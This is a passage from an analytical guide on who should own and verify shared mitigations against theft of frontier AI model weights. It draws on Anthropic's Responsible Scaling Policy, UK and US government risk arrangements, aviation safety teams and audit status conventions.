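| Cloud company, Head of Data Centre Security | Build the isolated cluster and remove its own administrators' standing access | A's specification, by 31 January | 31 March 2027 | A inspects 30 days of logs and finds no unapproved login or connection |
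| Chip designer, Head of Product Security | Repair flaws in the feature that keeps weights encrypted while in use | Test reports from A and the cloud company | 30 June 2027 | An independent laboratory repeats the attacks in those reports, and all of them fail |
| Developer B, Head of Security | As for A, with its own cloud company | The agency's briefing | 30 June 2027 | As for A |
| Developer C, Head of Security | As for A, with its own cloud company | The agency's briefing; four engineers on loan from A and B | 31 July 2027 | As for A, with a team that C did not choose |
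| Regulator, Director of AI Security | Issue a binding minimum standard for covered models | A statute that allows it; the agency's advice | 30 September 2027 | The standard is in force and applies to all three developers |
| Security agency, Head of Industry Protection | Brief the owners on hostile states' current methods, then try to break into each cluster | Security clearances for two people at each firm | Briefing 28 February, tests 31 October 2027 | Each owner confirms the briefing, and the agency confirms in writing that no serious finding remains open |
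| Nobody (the agency watches) | A developer beyond the regulator's reach holds equivalent weights | – | Review every quarter | None |
| Nobody (A's Head of Policy watches) | Someone publishes equivalent weights for anyone to download | – | Review every quarter | None |

Every closure criterion in the table requires evidence that someone other than the action's owner can produce or check. An action such as "Improve access controls" specifies no such evidence, so the owner could mark it closed after any improvement.

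The dependencies show where a delay would spread. If the security clearances take two months longer than planned, the actions of all three developers and the regulator may slip. A participant could reasonably spend its first week on the clearances instead of the cluster. C's row depends on engineers from A and B because, in Varian's model, once A and B are careful, they gain more from C's improvement than from further work on their own systems.

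The regulator's row may have no owner in some countries. The Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026 that legislation should block the training or release of models whose security has not kept pace with their capabilities. Until a country's legislature gives a regulator that power, the row belongs with the conditions nobody controls. In the meantime, the developers could adopt the standard by contract, but it would bind only those who sign.

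No row covers the outcome as a whole, because choosing who answers for that is a separate decision.

### Anthropic's two columns

Anthropic has tried a similar division in public. Since the rewrite in February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy has included a table of mitigations for each dangerous capability, with one column for the company's own plans and another for its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, both use this layout.

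One row concerns models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. In the company column, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 protections for a wider range of uses. It will also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share policy recommendations with governments. In the industry column, a developer should make "a strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even by stealing the model's weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security roughly in line with RAND's level 4.

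The gap is wider in the row on models that automate AI research. Anthropic commits to the moonshot projects, to keeping logs of all critical development work, and to using AI to search those logs for threats. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that no team, even one backed by a leading state, and no insider, even the chief executive, can use the models to cause a catastrophe.

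Version 3.4 also settles a doubt about the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose power to approve development and deployment decisions survived the rewrite.

Appendix A connects the two columns by making some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. The first two of its three scenarios apply to "highly capable" models, which in practice means models that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

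If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will match or exceed their overall standard, delaying if necessary. If one competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development or deployment.

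None of these commitments requires a delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. This case, the second line of the table of thefts, may be the most likely. According to WPXI, Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lasting lead will be hard to find. The second scenario fails as soon as one competitor cannot make its argument.

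*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models. The company does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has met the threshold, though it calls this assessment uncertain. METR's evaluators thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed it by mid-July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

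Anthropic can also change the threshold, and has done so. Version 3.0 of the policy set it at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Version 3.4 requires the pace to actually double, so AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes would not meet the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relayed a TechCrunch report that in early November the company was considering more changes to the policy.

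### The dispute over the second column

Anthropic defends the split as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one stopped development to build better protections while the rest went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

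The figures for the three firms give this some support. If A shut down entirely and nothing else changed, the overall chance of a theft would fall by only 3.3 percentage points, from 36.8% to 33.5%, because B and C would still be at risk.

But other things might change. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example also pushes rivals to race towards more powerful AI. If A's progress makes C hurry and neglect its security, A's departure could remove much more than 3.3 points. Nobody has a good estimate of that effect, and much of the disagreement depends on it.

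The second column would also make poor register entries. The recommendations have no dates, and because they are addressed to "a frontier developer", each company can read them as somebody else's job. A "strong argument" isn't a closure criterion unless someone has the authority to judge whether it is strong enough. Anthropic admits that developers may differ widely about this, and would like third parties to decide, ideally backed by national regulation. By contrast, at least one goal in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap had a target date and an agreed test, and Anthropic marked it complete in October.

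In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of two posts on the rewrite, Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about the whole policy. He found little in it that was likely to bind Anthropic, which can change the text whenever it wants. He thought the company should be trying very hard to do at least what it thinks everyone should have to do, but he did not read the policy as making that happen.

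Others object to how the column came about. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. The rewrite turned part of that commitment into advice. In the other post, thezvi thanked Anthropic for admitting that it was not going to keep its promises, but argued that people had relied on them and that breaking them made coordination between companies and governments harder. The same problem applies to any shared mitigation, because if B works on its part for a year after A promises to do the same, B loses that year when A changes its mind.

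Williams and Freund were also unhappy with the rewrite at first, and they still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but they now view it more favourably. A footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections. A company that expects to use such a clause has a reason to understate how much risk it is adding and to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, since that would trigger expensive duties. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep, and they point out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections.

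They also point out that the new wording changes Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future protections and could relax them if rivals were weak. It now starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if rivals are strong or far behind. The two rules may lead to the same result when competitors have good information about each other, but they usually don't. In that case the starting point, which is now lower, decides the outcome.

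The policy has one safeguard against using competitors as an excuse. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because competitors' models would pose the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The report must also explain how Anthropic's protections compare with its competitors'. This gives the decision to proceed clear owners, but still leaves nobody to carry out the recommendation.

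Anthropic is right that it cannot own the security of its rivals, but it is less convincing when it treats its own share of the second column the same way. "All developers reach level 4" contains at least two conditions, that Anthropic reaches it and that the others do, and only the second is outside the company's authority. Anthropic may have good reasons to decline the first, such as the cost and the small benefit while a rival remains careless. But those are reasons for accepting a risk, and a register would record them that way, with an owner and a date for reconsidering.

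Anthropic has shown that it can act on its own part without waiting for others. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developer intends). According to WPXI, no particular incident prompted the delay, and Amodei will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by then. The delay at least has a date and a named person with the authority to extend it, though the public does not know what evidence would satisfy him.

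## Choosing who answers for the whole

The joint entry on stolen weights assigns an action to each of seven organisations, but none of them answers for the result. Suppose all seven finish on time and a foreign state then steals the weights from a backup site that nobody had listed. Each organisation can truthfully show that it did its part. Someone should have been responsible for finding the backup site beforehand and, if it was missed, for explaining the failure to a board or a minister.

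A lead organisation is the one participant that answers for a shared mitigation as a whole. It checks that the list of conditions is complete, settles disputes, and judges whether the finished parts together achieve the outcome. A coordinator convenes the participants and tracks their work but cannot command them. Both chair meetings and send reminders, so they are hard to tell apart until a participant refuses to do something. A lead can then overrule the refusal or take it to someone who can, while a coordinator can only record it and ask again.

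### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Authority | Information | Incentives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One participant leads | Full over its own part, little over the rest | Excellent on its own subject, patchy elsewhere | Strong if it bears the loss, but it may favour itself | Low |
| A central office leads | Borrowed from a superior whom the participants share | Broad but second-hand | Fairly neutral between participants | Moderate: staff, and reports from everyone |
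| A joint industry-government body coordinates | None, except what members agree to | Very good if members trust each other | Strong if one member's failure hurts all of them | Moderate, and decisions are slow |
| A regulator takes charge | Legal, within a statute and a territory | What companies must disclose | Answers to the public, may be too cautious or too close to industry | High: a law, expert staff, compliance |

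A single participant should lead when it bears most of the loss and can replace the others. This is true of a developer that stores its model weights with a cloud company, since it would suffer from a theft and could move the weights elsewhere at some expense. Three rival developers do not meet these conditions. If one of them led, the others probably wouldn't let it inspect their security, and it might be tempted to demand measures that slow them down.

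A central office works best when the participants have a common superior, such as a president or a chief executive, because an office with the superior's support is hard to ignore. If the superior loses interest, the office can only coordinate, whatever its title.

Joint bodies suit participants who all suffer when any one of them fails, because they have a reason to tell each other the truth and keep their promises even if nobody can force them to. But if every decision needs consensus, a joint body can do only what its most reluctant member will accept.

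When a participant can gain by doing less than its share, as careless developer C can, the group probably needs a regulator to enforce the standard of care that Varian found necessary. But passing a statute can take years, and it is harder to enforce across borders. A regulator that takes charge of a mitigation also judges its own work, so somebody else should audit that work.

### The UK's lead departments

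The British government has long used the first arrangement for national emergencies. It keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment of the most serious risks over the next two to five years and gives each risk a lead government department, the one that deals with the subject day to day. The lead department must identify serious risks in its area and make sure plans exist for preparing, responding and recovering.

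The Department of Health and Social Care owned the risk of a pandemic, so it was in charge when Covid-19 arrived in early 2020. The disease soon closed schools, disrupted borders and stopped millions of people from working. Other departments were responsible for those areas, and the health department could not give them orders.

The Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Heather Hallett, published its Module 1 report on the country's preparedness in July 2024. It concluded that the lead department model was "not appropriate" for whole-system emergencies, which involve all levels of government along with businesses and charities. The Inquiry had heard that by June 2020 officials had fully dealt with only eight of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal of a flu pandemic. Some of those lessons needed work outside the health department, such as studying the effects of closing schools.

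Hallett recommended that the government abolish the model for such emergencies and have the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, lead instead. The Cabinet Office would monitor other departments' preparations, help them correct problems, and take unresolved problems to a single committee of ministers chaired by the government's leader or deputy leader.

In its response, the UK Government (2025) agreed that the Cabinet Office should do more but kept the lead department model, even for catastrophic risks. It argued that the model provides a clear line of accountability, and that responsibility should sit with the body that best understands a risk and has the right relationships and the means to act. It also argued that no single organisation can manage these risks alone.

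The first argument is weaker than it seems, because a health minister can be accountable for a pandemic plan without having the authority to make the education department prepare for school closures. The argument about expertise is better. A central office that took over pandemic planning from the health department would need its own epidemiologists, or would have to ask the health department anyway. And a different lead might not have corrected one of the worst errors the Inquiry found, which was that the UK had prepared mainly for influenza.

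The government did adopt several of the duties Hallett wanted for the Cabinet Office, including helping departments correct problems and escalating issues to a ministerial committee. That committee began work in July 2024 under the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister who was neither the prime minister nor the deputy prime minister. A board of senior officials below the committee meets monthly. The Cabinet Office also published a revised list of which department owns which risk.

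According to Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, Hallett had called a different recommendation the most important of her ten, which was to create an independent statutory body to advise on the country's preparations and assess them. Ministers accepted the need for independent advice but did not commit to creating the body, because the government would "always remain responsible and accountable" for policy and spending. That is true, but an adviser with no power over spending would leave ministers just as accountable and better informed.

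Since then, the government has mostly clarified what happens once an emergency begins. In April 2025 it updated the Amber Book, its guide to managing crises. The guide now recommends two Cabinet committees by default, one for strategy and one for operations, and explains how to set up a taskforce for a long crisis. A Resilience Action Plan followed in July. According to the UK Government (2026), by March 2026 officials had drafted an operating plan for each catastrophic risk, setting out who makes decisions and how. A dashboard tracks the government's promises to the Inquiry.

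The lead department still answers for preparation, while the Cabinet Office is expected to lead the response to a catastrophe, working closely with that department. The prime minister decides when to move to a centrally led response. The handover could go wrong if the department waits for the Cabinet Office to step in while the Cabinet Office waits for the prime minister. Written trigger points in the plans should help, though nobody will know how much until a real emergency tests them.

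All of these departments work for one prime minister, who can quickly settle any dispute between them, yet they left work on the lessons from a rehearsal unfinished for more than three years. AI companies and governments that share a mitigation have no one with that authority over both, so the same problem is likely to be worse for them.

### An American plan with an owner for every task

In May 2018, the White House abolished the post of Cybersecurity Coordinator. The United States' cyber strategy that year did not say which official was responsible overall for coordinating the work. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggested that Congress create a White House leadership position with suitable authority, for example over budgets. Congress created a central office, the Office of the National Cyber Director, in January 2021.

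The White House published a new cybersecurity strategy in March 2023 and an implementation plan with 69 initiatives that July. For each initiative, the plan named a responsible agency, any contributing entities, and the quarter in which the work should finish. The responsible agency was accountable for leading the initiative, and the contributing entities provided expertise, money or related work. For instance, the Justice Department was to expand its units for disrupting criminal hackers and hire more lawyers who specialise in cybercrime.

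GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) compared the strategy and the plan with six features that a national strategy should have, and found four fully addressed, including the division of roles. The Director's staff met every month with the official leading each agency's work, shared a list of contacts for all 69 initiatives, and could take disputes to the departments' assistant and deputy secretaries. The staff told GAO that agencies had completed 10 of the 11 initiatives due by the end of September 2023. That is a good rate, although initiatives due within three months of the plan's publication were probably among the easier ones.

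The auditors were less satisfied with how the office measured success. Each initiative had deliverables and dates, but the plan had no measure of whether the country was becoming more secure. The staff proposed to judge the plan by the percentage of initiatives that agencies finished on time. By that standard, the Justice Department could succeed by hiring its lawyers on schedule, even if ransomware gangs were stealing more than ever.

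GAO pointed out that the Treasury already collected figures on ransomware, with reported incidents totalling about $886 million in 2021. The Director's office replied that GAO's examples measured outputs, and that measuring outcomes in cybersecurity was still an open research problem. The objection is reasonable for one example, the number of alerts the government sends, because more alerts don't necessarily mean fewer break-ins. Money lost to ransomware is much closer to an outcome, though the figure also depends on how many victims report their losses. An office that has only completion rates can report progress on each of the 69 parts but can't show whether together they are working.

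The plan also lacked cost estimates. The Director's staff said that estimating the cost of the whole plan was unrealistic, because much of the spending was already in agencies' ordinary budgets, and that federal rules restricted the disclosure of future budget plans. GAO wanted estimates only for the initiatives likely to be expensive. This seems a modest request, because an agency that accepts an action without knowing its cost has made a fairly weak promise.

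The deeper limit was the Director's authority. By law, the Director advises the president, monitors how well agencies carry out the strategy, and reviews their proposed budgets. But the review results only in advice to the agency head about whether the budget fits the strategy. In a later case on federal cyber workforce data, the Director's office told GAO that it depended on the government's budget and personnel offices to issue guidance to agencies. GAO still sees value in having one leader. In 2025 it wanted the Director to lead preparations for quantum computers, which may one day break today's encryption, so that the government could hold the participants accountable, according to Nextgov's *National Cyber Director should lead quantum cyber preparations, GAO says* (2025).

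The office had no confirmed director between February and December 2023, so an acting director was in charge when the plan came out. The second version, in May 2024, had 100 initiatives. As of August 2025, both of GAO's recommendations remained open, and the office expected to add outcome measures in a 2026 update. In March 2026 the Trump administration issued its own cyber strategy, a short statement of priorities without a list of agencies and due dates. Anyone relying on an initiative in the old plan then had to ask whether its owner was still working on it.

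### How American airlines agreed on safety

The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) shows that a body can get a lot done without the power to give orders. Airlines, aircraft manufacturers, unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) formed it in 1997 to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights 80% by 2007.

CAST works by consensus and voluntary commitment. According to slides on its strategy from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, analysts study accident and safety data, the members set priorities and agree on problems and solutions, and each member then builds its tasks into its existing work. CAST calls the resulting measures safety enhancements. Its detailed plans list one organisation to coordinate each enhancement overall (the lead) and another to complete each output (the action owner).

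One early enhancement was meant to stop pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, usually in darkness or cloud. The remedy was a device that compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain and warns the crew. No participant could have completed the enhancement alone, because the manufacturers had to supply the device, the airlines had to fit it and train pilots to respond, and the FAA had to approve it.

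The risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but it is uncertain how much of the fall was due to CAST. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* credits the safety enhancements. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", and NHTSA (2016), the US road safety regulator, repeats that wording. There is no comparable country without a CAST to serve as a control, and fatal accidents are so rare that a single crash can change the percentage noticeably.

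In 2000 the FAA issued a rule requiring terrain warning devices on most airliners by 2005, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the voluntary programme from that of the rule in the statistics. CAST probably made the rule easier to adopt, because the airlines had already agreed that the device was worth having.

CAST then aimed to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of more than 15,000 earlier occasions when planes and helicopters had come close to each other there. The danger arose between organisations, and nobody had acted in time on the records that showed it. The industry and the government have since moved their older safety teams into the new US Aviation Safety Team, which is meant to bring together data and senior decision-makers from across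 aviation.

Frontier AI lacks several of the conditions that helped CAST. Airlines lose passengers when a rival crashes, and they have little to gain from going without terrain warning systems. An AI developer that skips a month of security work, however, may release its model a month earlier. Aviation also had decades of accident data and a death rate that everyone accepted as the measure of success. The FAA could ground an airline, so CAST's members knew it might force them to act if the voluntary effort failed.

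### The accord and its overseer

The nearest American equivalent for AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI on 29 September 2026. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies promised to set up strong internal controls on what their models can do, form teams to run those controls, work with independent auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding and, according to the Associated Press, said he would name someone to oversee it.

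Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that on 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. But the announcement did not indicate its authority or oversight duties, and nothing released by the time of El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* gave it a role in enforcing the accord. By contrast, the National Cyber Director has a role set out in statute and a right to review budgets.

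Task force members met the companies on 3 December and agreed the first dates, which appear in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Date | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
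| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance |

These commitments are clearer than the ones the accord had in September. An outsider should be able to tell in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The last date is less firm, because a company can aim to hold a meeting and fail. All four commitments also concern only what happens inside a single company. If every signatory meets all of them, the public will have six sets of internal controls but nobody who answers for whether they are enough together.

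The companies also agreed to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and stressed the need for standards for auditing their controls, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. Without a common standard, six auditors could each apply a different test, and the least demanding auditor might attract the most clients.

Clayton and his colleagues have more power in their other jobs than the Force appears to have. As intelligence director, Clayton can set priorities for the agencies that track hostile hackers, so he could help arrange the briefing that the three developers in the joint entry need. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public, perhaps including those that break published safety promises. Emil Michael is under secretary for research and engineering at the Defense Department, which buys AI. A participant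 that wants help would do well to check which of these posts has the power it needs.

The Force's purpose makes it a problematic choice to lead. Trump said it should coordinate the federal effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). If a mitigation required American companies to delay a model for three months, the Force would have the same conflict of interest as a Head of Research who owns a risk and also has a release date to meet.

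Reports conflict on whether the accord will become law. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Washington was considering giving it legal force, while El Cronista reported that Trump had ruled out federal regulation of AI. A company should plan on the assumption that it won't become law, in which case a signatory that misses a date risks little more than embarrassment from the accord itself.

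### Four other candidates

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to develop safety practices and share what they learn. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its staff can bring together engineers from rival companies, which a government may find difficult. But the Forum answers to the companies that pay for it, and its director would find it awkward to announce that a member's security was too weak. Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but were not among the first six members, so the Forum needs a way to include them if it is to coordinate all the signatories' work.

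The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST, which also wrote the risk register template. The Commerce Department formed it in 2025 from the former US AI Safety Institute and made it the industry's main government contact for testing models. It evaluates capabilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking, and helps develop voluntary standards. Developers can refuse to take part. The Center could reasonably write the common audit standard that the accord lacks, but it would have no power to make anyone use it.

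The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its researchers test models by agreement with the developers and have considerable expertise. Their findings can embarrass a company or persuade it to fix a flaw before release. The Institute would make a strong action owner for testing but a weak lead, because it cannot block a release.

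The EU AI Office is backed by legal power because the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. The Act's duties apply to any company that places such a model on that market, including American companies.

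One of those duties concerns stolen weights. The provider of a model with systemic risk, meaning one capable enough to cause large-scale harm, must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. A developer can't fully excuse itself by saying the servers belong to a cloud company. The Act therefore makes one organisation answer for a supply chain, and leaves it to arrange the remaining responsibilities with its suppliers by contract.

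| Body | Whom it can compel | Where its power ends | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody | At its members' consent | Coordinator between companies |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nobody | At developers' consent | Writing standards, testing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nobody | At developers' consent | Testing |
| EU AI Office | Providers of models sold in the EU | At the EU market, and at national security | Lead for duties under the Act |
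| Super Intelligence Force | Nobody, on present evidence | Its authority is unstated | Coordinator between US agencies |

### A mitigation that crosses borders

Suppose Developer A is American, sells its model in Europe, and keeps copies of the weights in Texas, Finland and the United Arab Emirates. An American security agency learns that a hostile state can exploit a flaw in the chips at all three sites. The mitigation is to repair the chips within two weeks and remove the weights from any site that misses the deadline.

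The AI Office could order A to fix the problem and threaten A's access to the European market. But it could not make the American agency reveal what it knows, and a formal order might take longer than two weeks. Clayton could ask the agency to warn A, though the Force's published role gives him no power to order A to move the weights. The British and American institutes could test the repair if A invited them. The Frontier Model Forum could pass a warning to B and C. None of these bodies has authority in all three countries.

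A should lead on protecting its own weights wherever it keeps them. It can immediately delete the copy it keeps in the Emirates, subject to its contracts, without asking any government, and it bears much of the loss if someone steals the weights. A's chief executive should answer for the result, because the Head of Security may not have the power to close a site that earns money.

That solution fails for the larger outcome in the joint entry, which covers equivalent weights at three developers, because A cannot close B's sites. The AI Office comes closest to being able to lead, since it can hold all three to the same legal duty if they all sell in Europe. It has no authority over a developer that sells only in China, or only to its own country's army, and it's less clear how far the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

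The participants can still divide the outcome and write down who answers for each part, as in the following example. Each organisation would have to accept its row before anyone relied on it.

| Part of the outcome | Who answers | Power it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| No state steals A's weights, at any site | A's chief executive (B and C likewise) | Choosing where the weights go, and whether to train |
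| Every developer that sells in the EU protects its weights adequately | EU AI Office | The AI Act |
| American developers hear about new threats in time | Director of National Intelligence | Setting priorities for the intelligence agencies |
| The joint list of conditions stays complete | Frontier Model Forum, as coordinator | Members' agreement only |
| No developer anywhere loses equivalent weights | Nobody | – |

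The fourth row will probably cause the most trouble in daily work, because the Forum would depend on each developer to disclose everywhere it keeps a copy. The developers could reduce that problem by agreeing in advance that any of them may take a disputed item to the AI Office, which can demand documents from a provider that won't answer the Forum. Whoever watches the last row should report to the chief executives and governments that rely on the other four.

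## Recording status that others can check

The person or organisation responsible for a shared mitigation has to rely on what the other participants report. A manager inside one company can ask an engineer to show her the new access controls. But if the Frontier Model Forum kept a joint list of mitigations against the theft of model weights, its staff might have only a spreadsheet in which a cloud company had typed "in progress".

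A reader learns very little from the label "in progress". A secure cluster with that label might be finished except for one test, or it might be only a ticket that an engineer opened in March and forgot. The label also never expires, so an owner can leave it in place for a year without lying.

### Activity, output, effectiveness and risk

A status can describe what people are doing, what they have delivered, whether it works, or how much risk is left. Suppose a security agency has agreed to set up a channel for warning three developers about new attacks.

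| What the status reports | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The agency and the developers have met four times | Nothing exists yet |
| Completed output | There is an encrypted line, and two people at each developer have clearance to use it | Nobody answers it at night |
| Tested effectiveness | In three unannounced drills, every developer began the right repair within four hours | The agency may not know about the next attack |
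| Residual risk | The participants put the chance of a theft this year at 25%, down from 37% | The estimate may be badly off |

Evidence further down the table is more useful, but it takes more work to gather and is less certain. Counting meetings is easy, while estimating residual risk takes a lot of judgement. For most important actions, tested effectiveness is the best status to ask for. The key control indicators in Campos and colleagues' register measure it, and the risk owner can use it to revise the estimate of residual risk.

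People can easily read too much into large output counts. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said in November the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. An outsider can't tell from that number how many of the issues were serious, how many remain, or whether the systems could now withstand a state's hackers. Amodei added that the number was representative of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry, so it may partly reflect how good the tools have become at finding issues.

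Even a tested result goes out of date. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a safeguard that was off for eleven months on contractors' traffic. An unedited register entry listing those filters as "deployed" would have been wrong about that traffic throughout that period. Each status should therefore carry the date of its latest evidence and a date on which it changes to "unknown".

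### Writing a closure criterion

A good closure criterion leads two people with opposite interests to the same verdict. "Warning channel operational" fails, because the agency could mean that the line exists while a developer could mean that warnings arrive in time to help. A better version would be:

"During March 2027, the agency sends each developer three unannounced test warnings, at least one at night. Each time, the engineer on call identifies the affected machines and starts the repair within four hours. An outside laboratory checks the logs and sends the result to the coordinator. The result expires after six months."

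The participants need to agree on this before the work starts. Otherwise, the agency may not realise until April that it meant six hours.

They should also know how much the test can establish. A developer that responds in time to only 80% of warnings would pass all three drills about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). To get that chance below 5%, the agency would have to run 14 drills, which might annoy the engineers enough that they stop taking warnings seriously. Three drills may be a sensible compromise, as long as the register shows there were only three.

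The action owner should supply the evidence but not decide whether it is good enough, since she looks better if the action closes. A participant that depends on the work has a reason to be strict, but is sometimes too strict. For example, a developer might keep asking its cloud company for more security because the cloud company has to pay for it. An outside tester has less at stake but needs access and payment. For a major action, the tester could grade the evidence and the lead organisation could settle disputes, keeping any disagreement visible in the register. For a minor action, a colleague from another team can probably check the evidence.

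After the drills are finished and the action is closed, the risk itself is still open, and its owner has to decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable and when to review it next.

### Who marks the work in three American systems

US federal agencies keep a plan of action and milestones, or POA&M, for weaknesses in their computer systems. The plan lists each weakness with the office responsible, the money needed, the milestones and the due date. A 2001 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget set two rules that a shared register could copy. Agencies must leave the original completion date in place and record changes separately, and they may mark a weakness "completed" only after fully resolving it and testing the fix.

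Agencies have not always kept to this. In audits during the 2010s, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs repeatedly found missed milestones, outdated entries, and weaknesses that staff had closed without enough supporting documents. The department both made the repairs and kept the record of them, so an outdated entry could easily survive until the next audit.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations to regulators and companies, but it cannot order anyone to follow them. The recipient writes back to explain what it has done or plans to do, and the board, rather than the recipient, grades the response.

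| NTSB status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open – Acceptable Response | The recipient's plan would satisfy the board, but the work isn't finished |
| Open – Unacceptable Response | The board disagrees with the recipient's plan or pace, and keeps asking |
| Closed – Acceptable Action | The recipient did what the board asked |
| Closed – Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient met the aim in another way |
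| Closed – Unacceptable Action | The recipient did not do it, and the board has stopped expecting it to |

Most registers lack the last status. The board recommended, for instance, that the FAA require a separate restraint for children under two on aircraft, instead of letting parents hold them. The FAA declined, arguing that the price of an extra seat would lead some families to drive instead, which is more dangerous. The board eventually closed the recommendation and marked the FAA's response unacceptable. A reader can see that the matter is over and that the two bodies never agreed, whereas a plain "closed" would hide the disagreement.

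GAO also grades the agencies it audits, using the main labels "open", "open and partially addressed", "closed as implemented" and "closed as not implemented". Its staff look for evidence before accepting that an agency has acted. By contrast, the count of 10 cybersecurity initiatives completed out of 11 came from the National Cyber Director's own staff.

Both bodies report fairly high success rates. The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and by its long-run count recipients have acted acceptably on about 80% of them. GAO checks each year's recommendations four years later, and in the early 2020s it found that agencies had implemented roughly 70% to 77%. These figures suggest that public grades and persistent reminders can partly make up for having no power to give orders.

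Acceptance rates don't measure how much safer travel or government became. Some recipients would have acted anyway, and an auditor can raise its rate by making easier recommendations. The rates also count a recommendation for a new warning label the same as one for a new braking system. For example, the NTSB's recommendations for technology that stops a train automatically when its crew makes a mistake counted the same as any others. The board began pressing for this technology after two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, and American railways finished installing it on the required lines in December 2020. The board counted more than 150 accidents in the intervening years that the technology could have prevented, with over 300 deaths.

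### How nine out of ten can mean nothing

Combining several statuses into one can also mislead. Suppose a mitigation needs parts from five partners, each with an independent 90% chance of delivering on time. The chance that all five deliver on time is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A coordinator who averages the five forecasts will report 90%, which is correct as the expected share of parts delivered on time but much too high as the chance that the mitigation will be complete. For a 90% chance of having all five parts on time, each partner would need to be about 98% reliable.

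Delays are rarely independent. Suppose each of five partners has a 90% chance of delivering on time. If all five are waiting for the same security clearances, they will tend to be late together, and the chance that all deliver on time could be as high as 90%. If no two delays ever coincided, it would be 50%. The coordinator should ask what the partners' schedules have in common before multiplying their probabilities.

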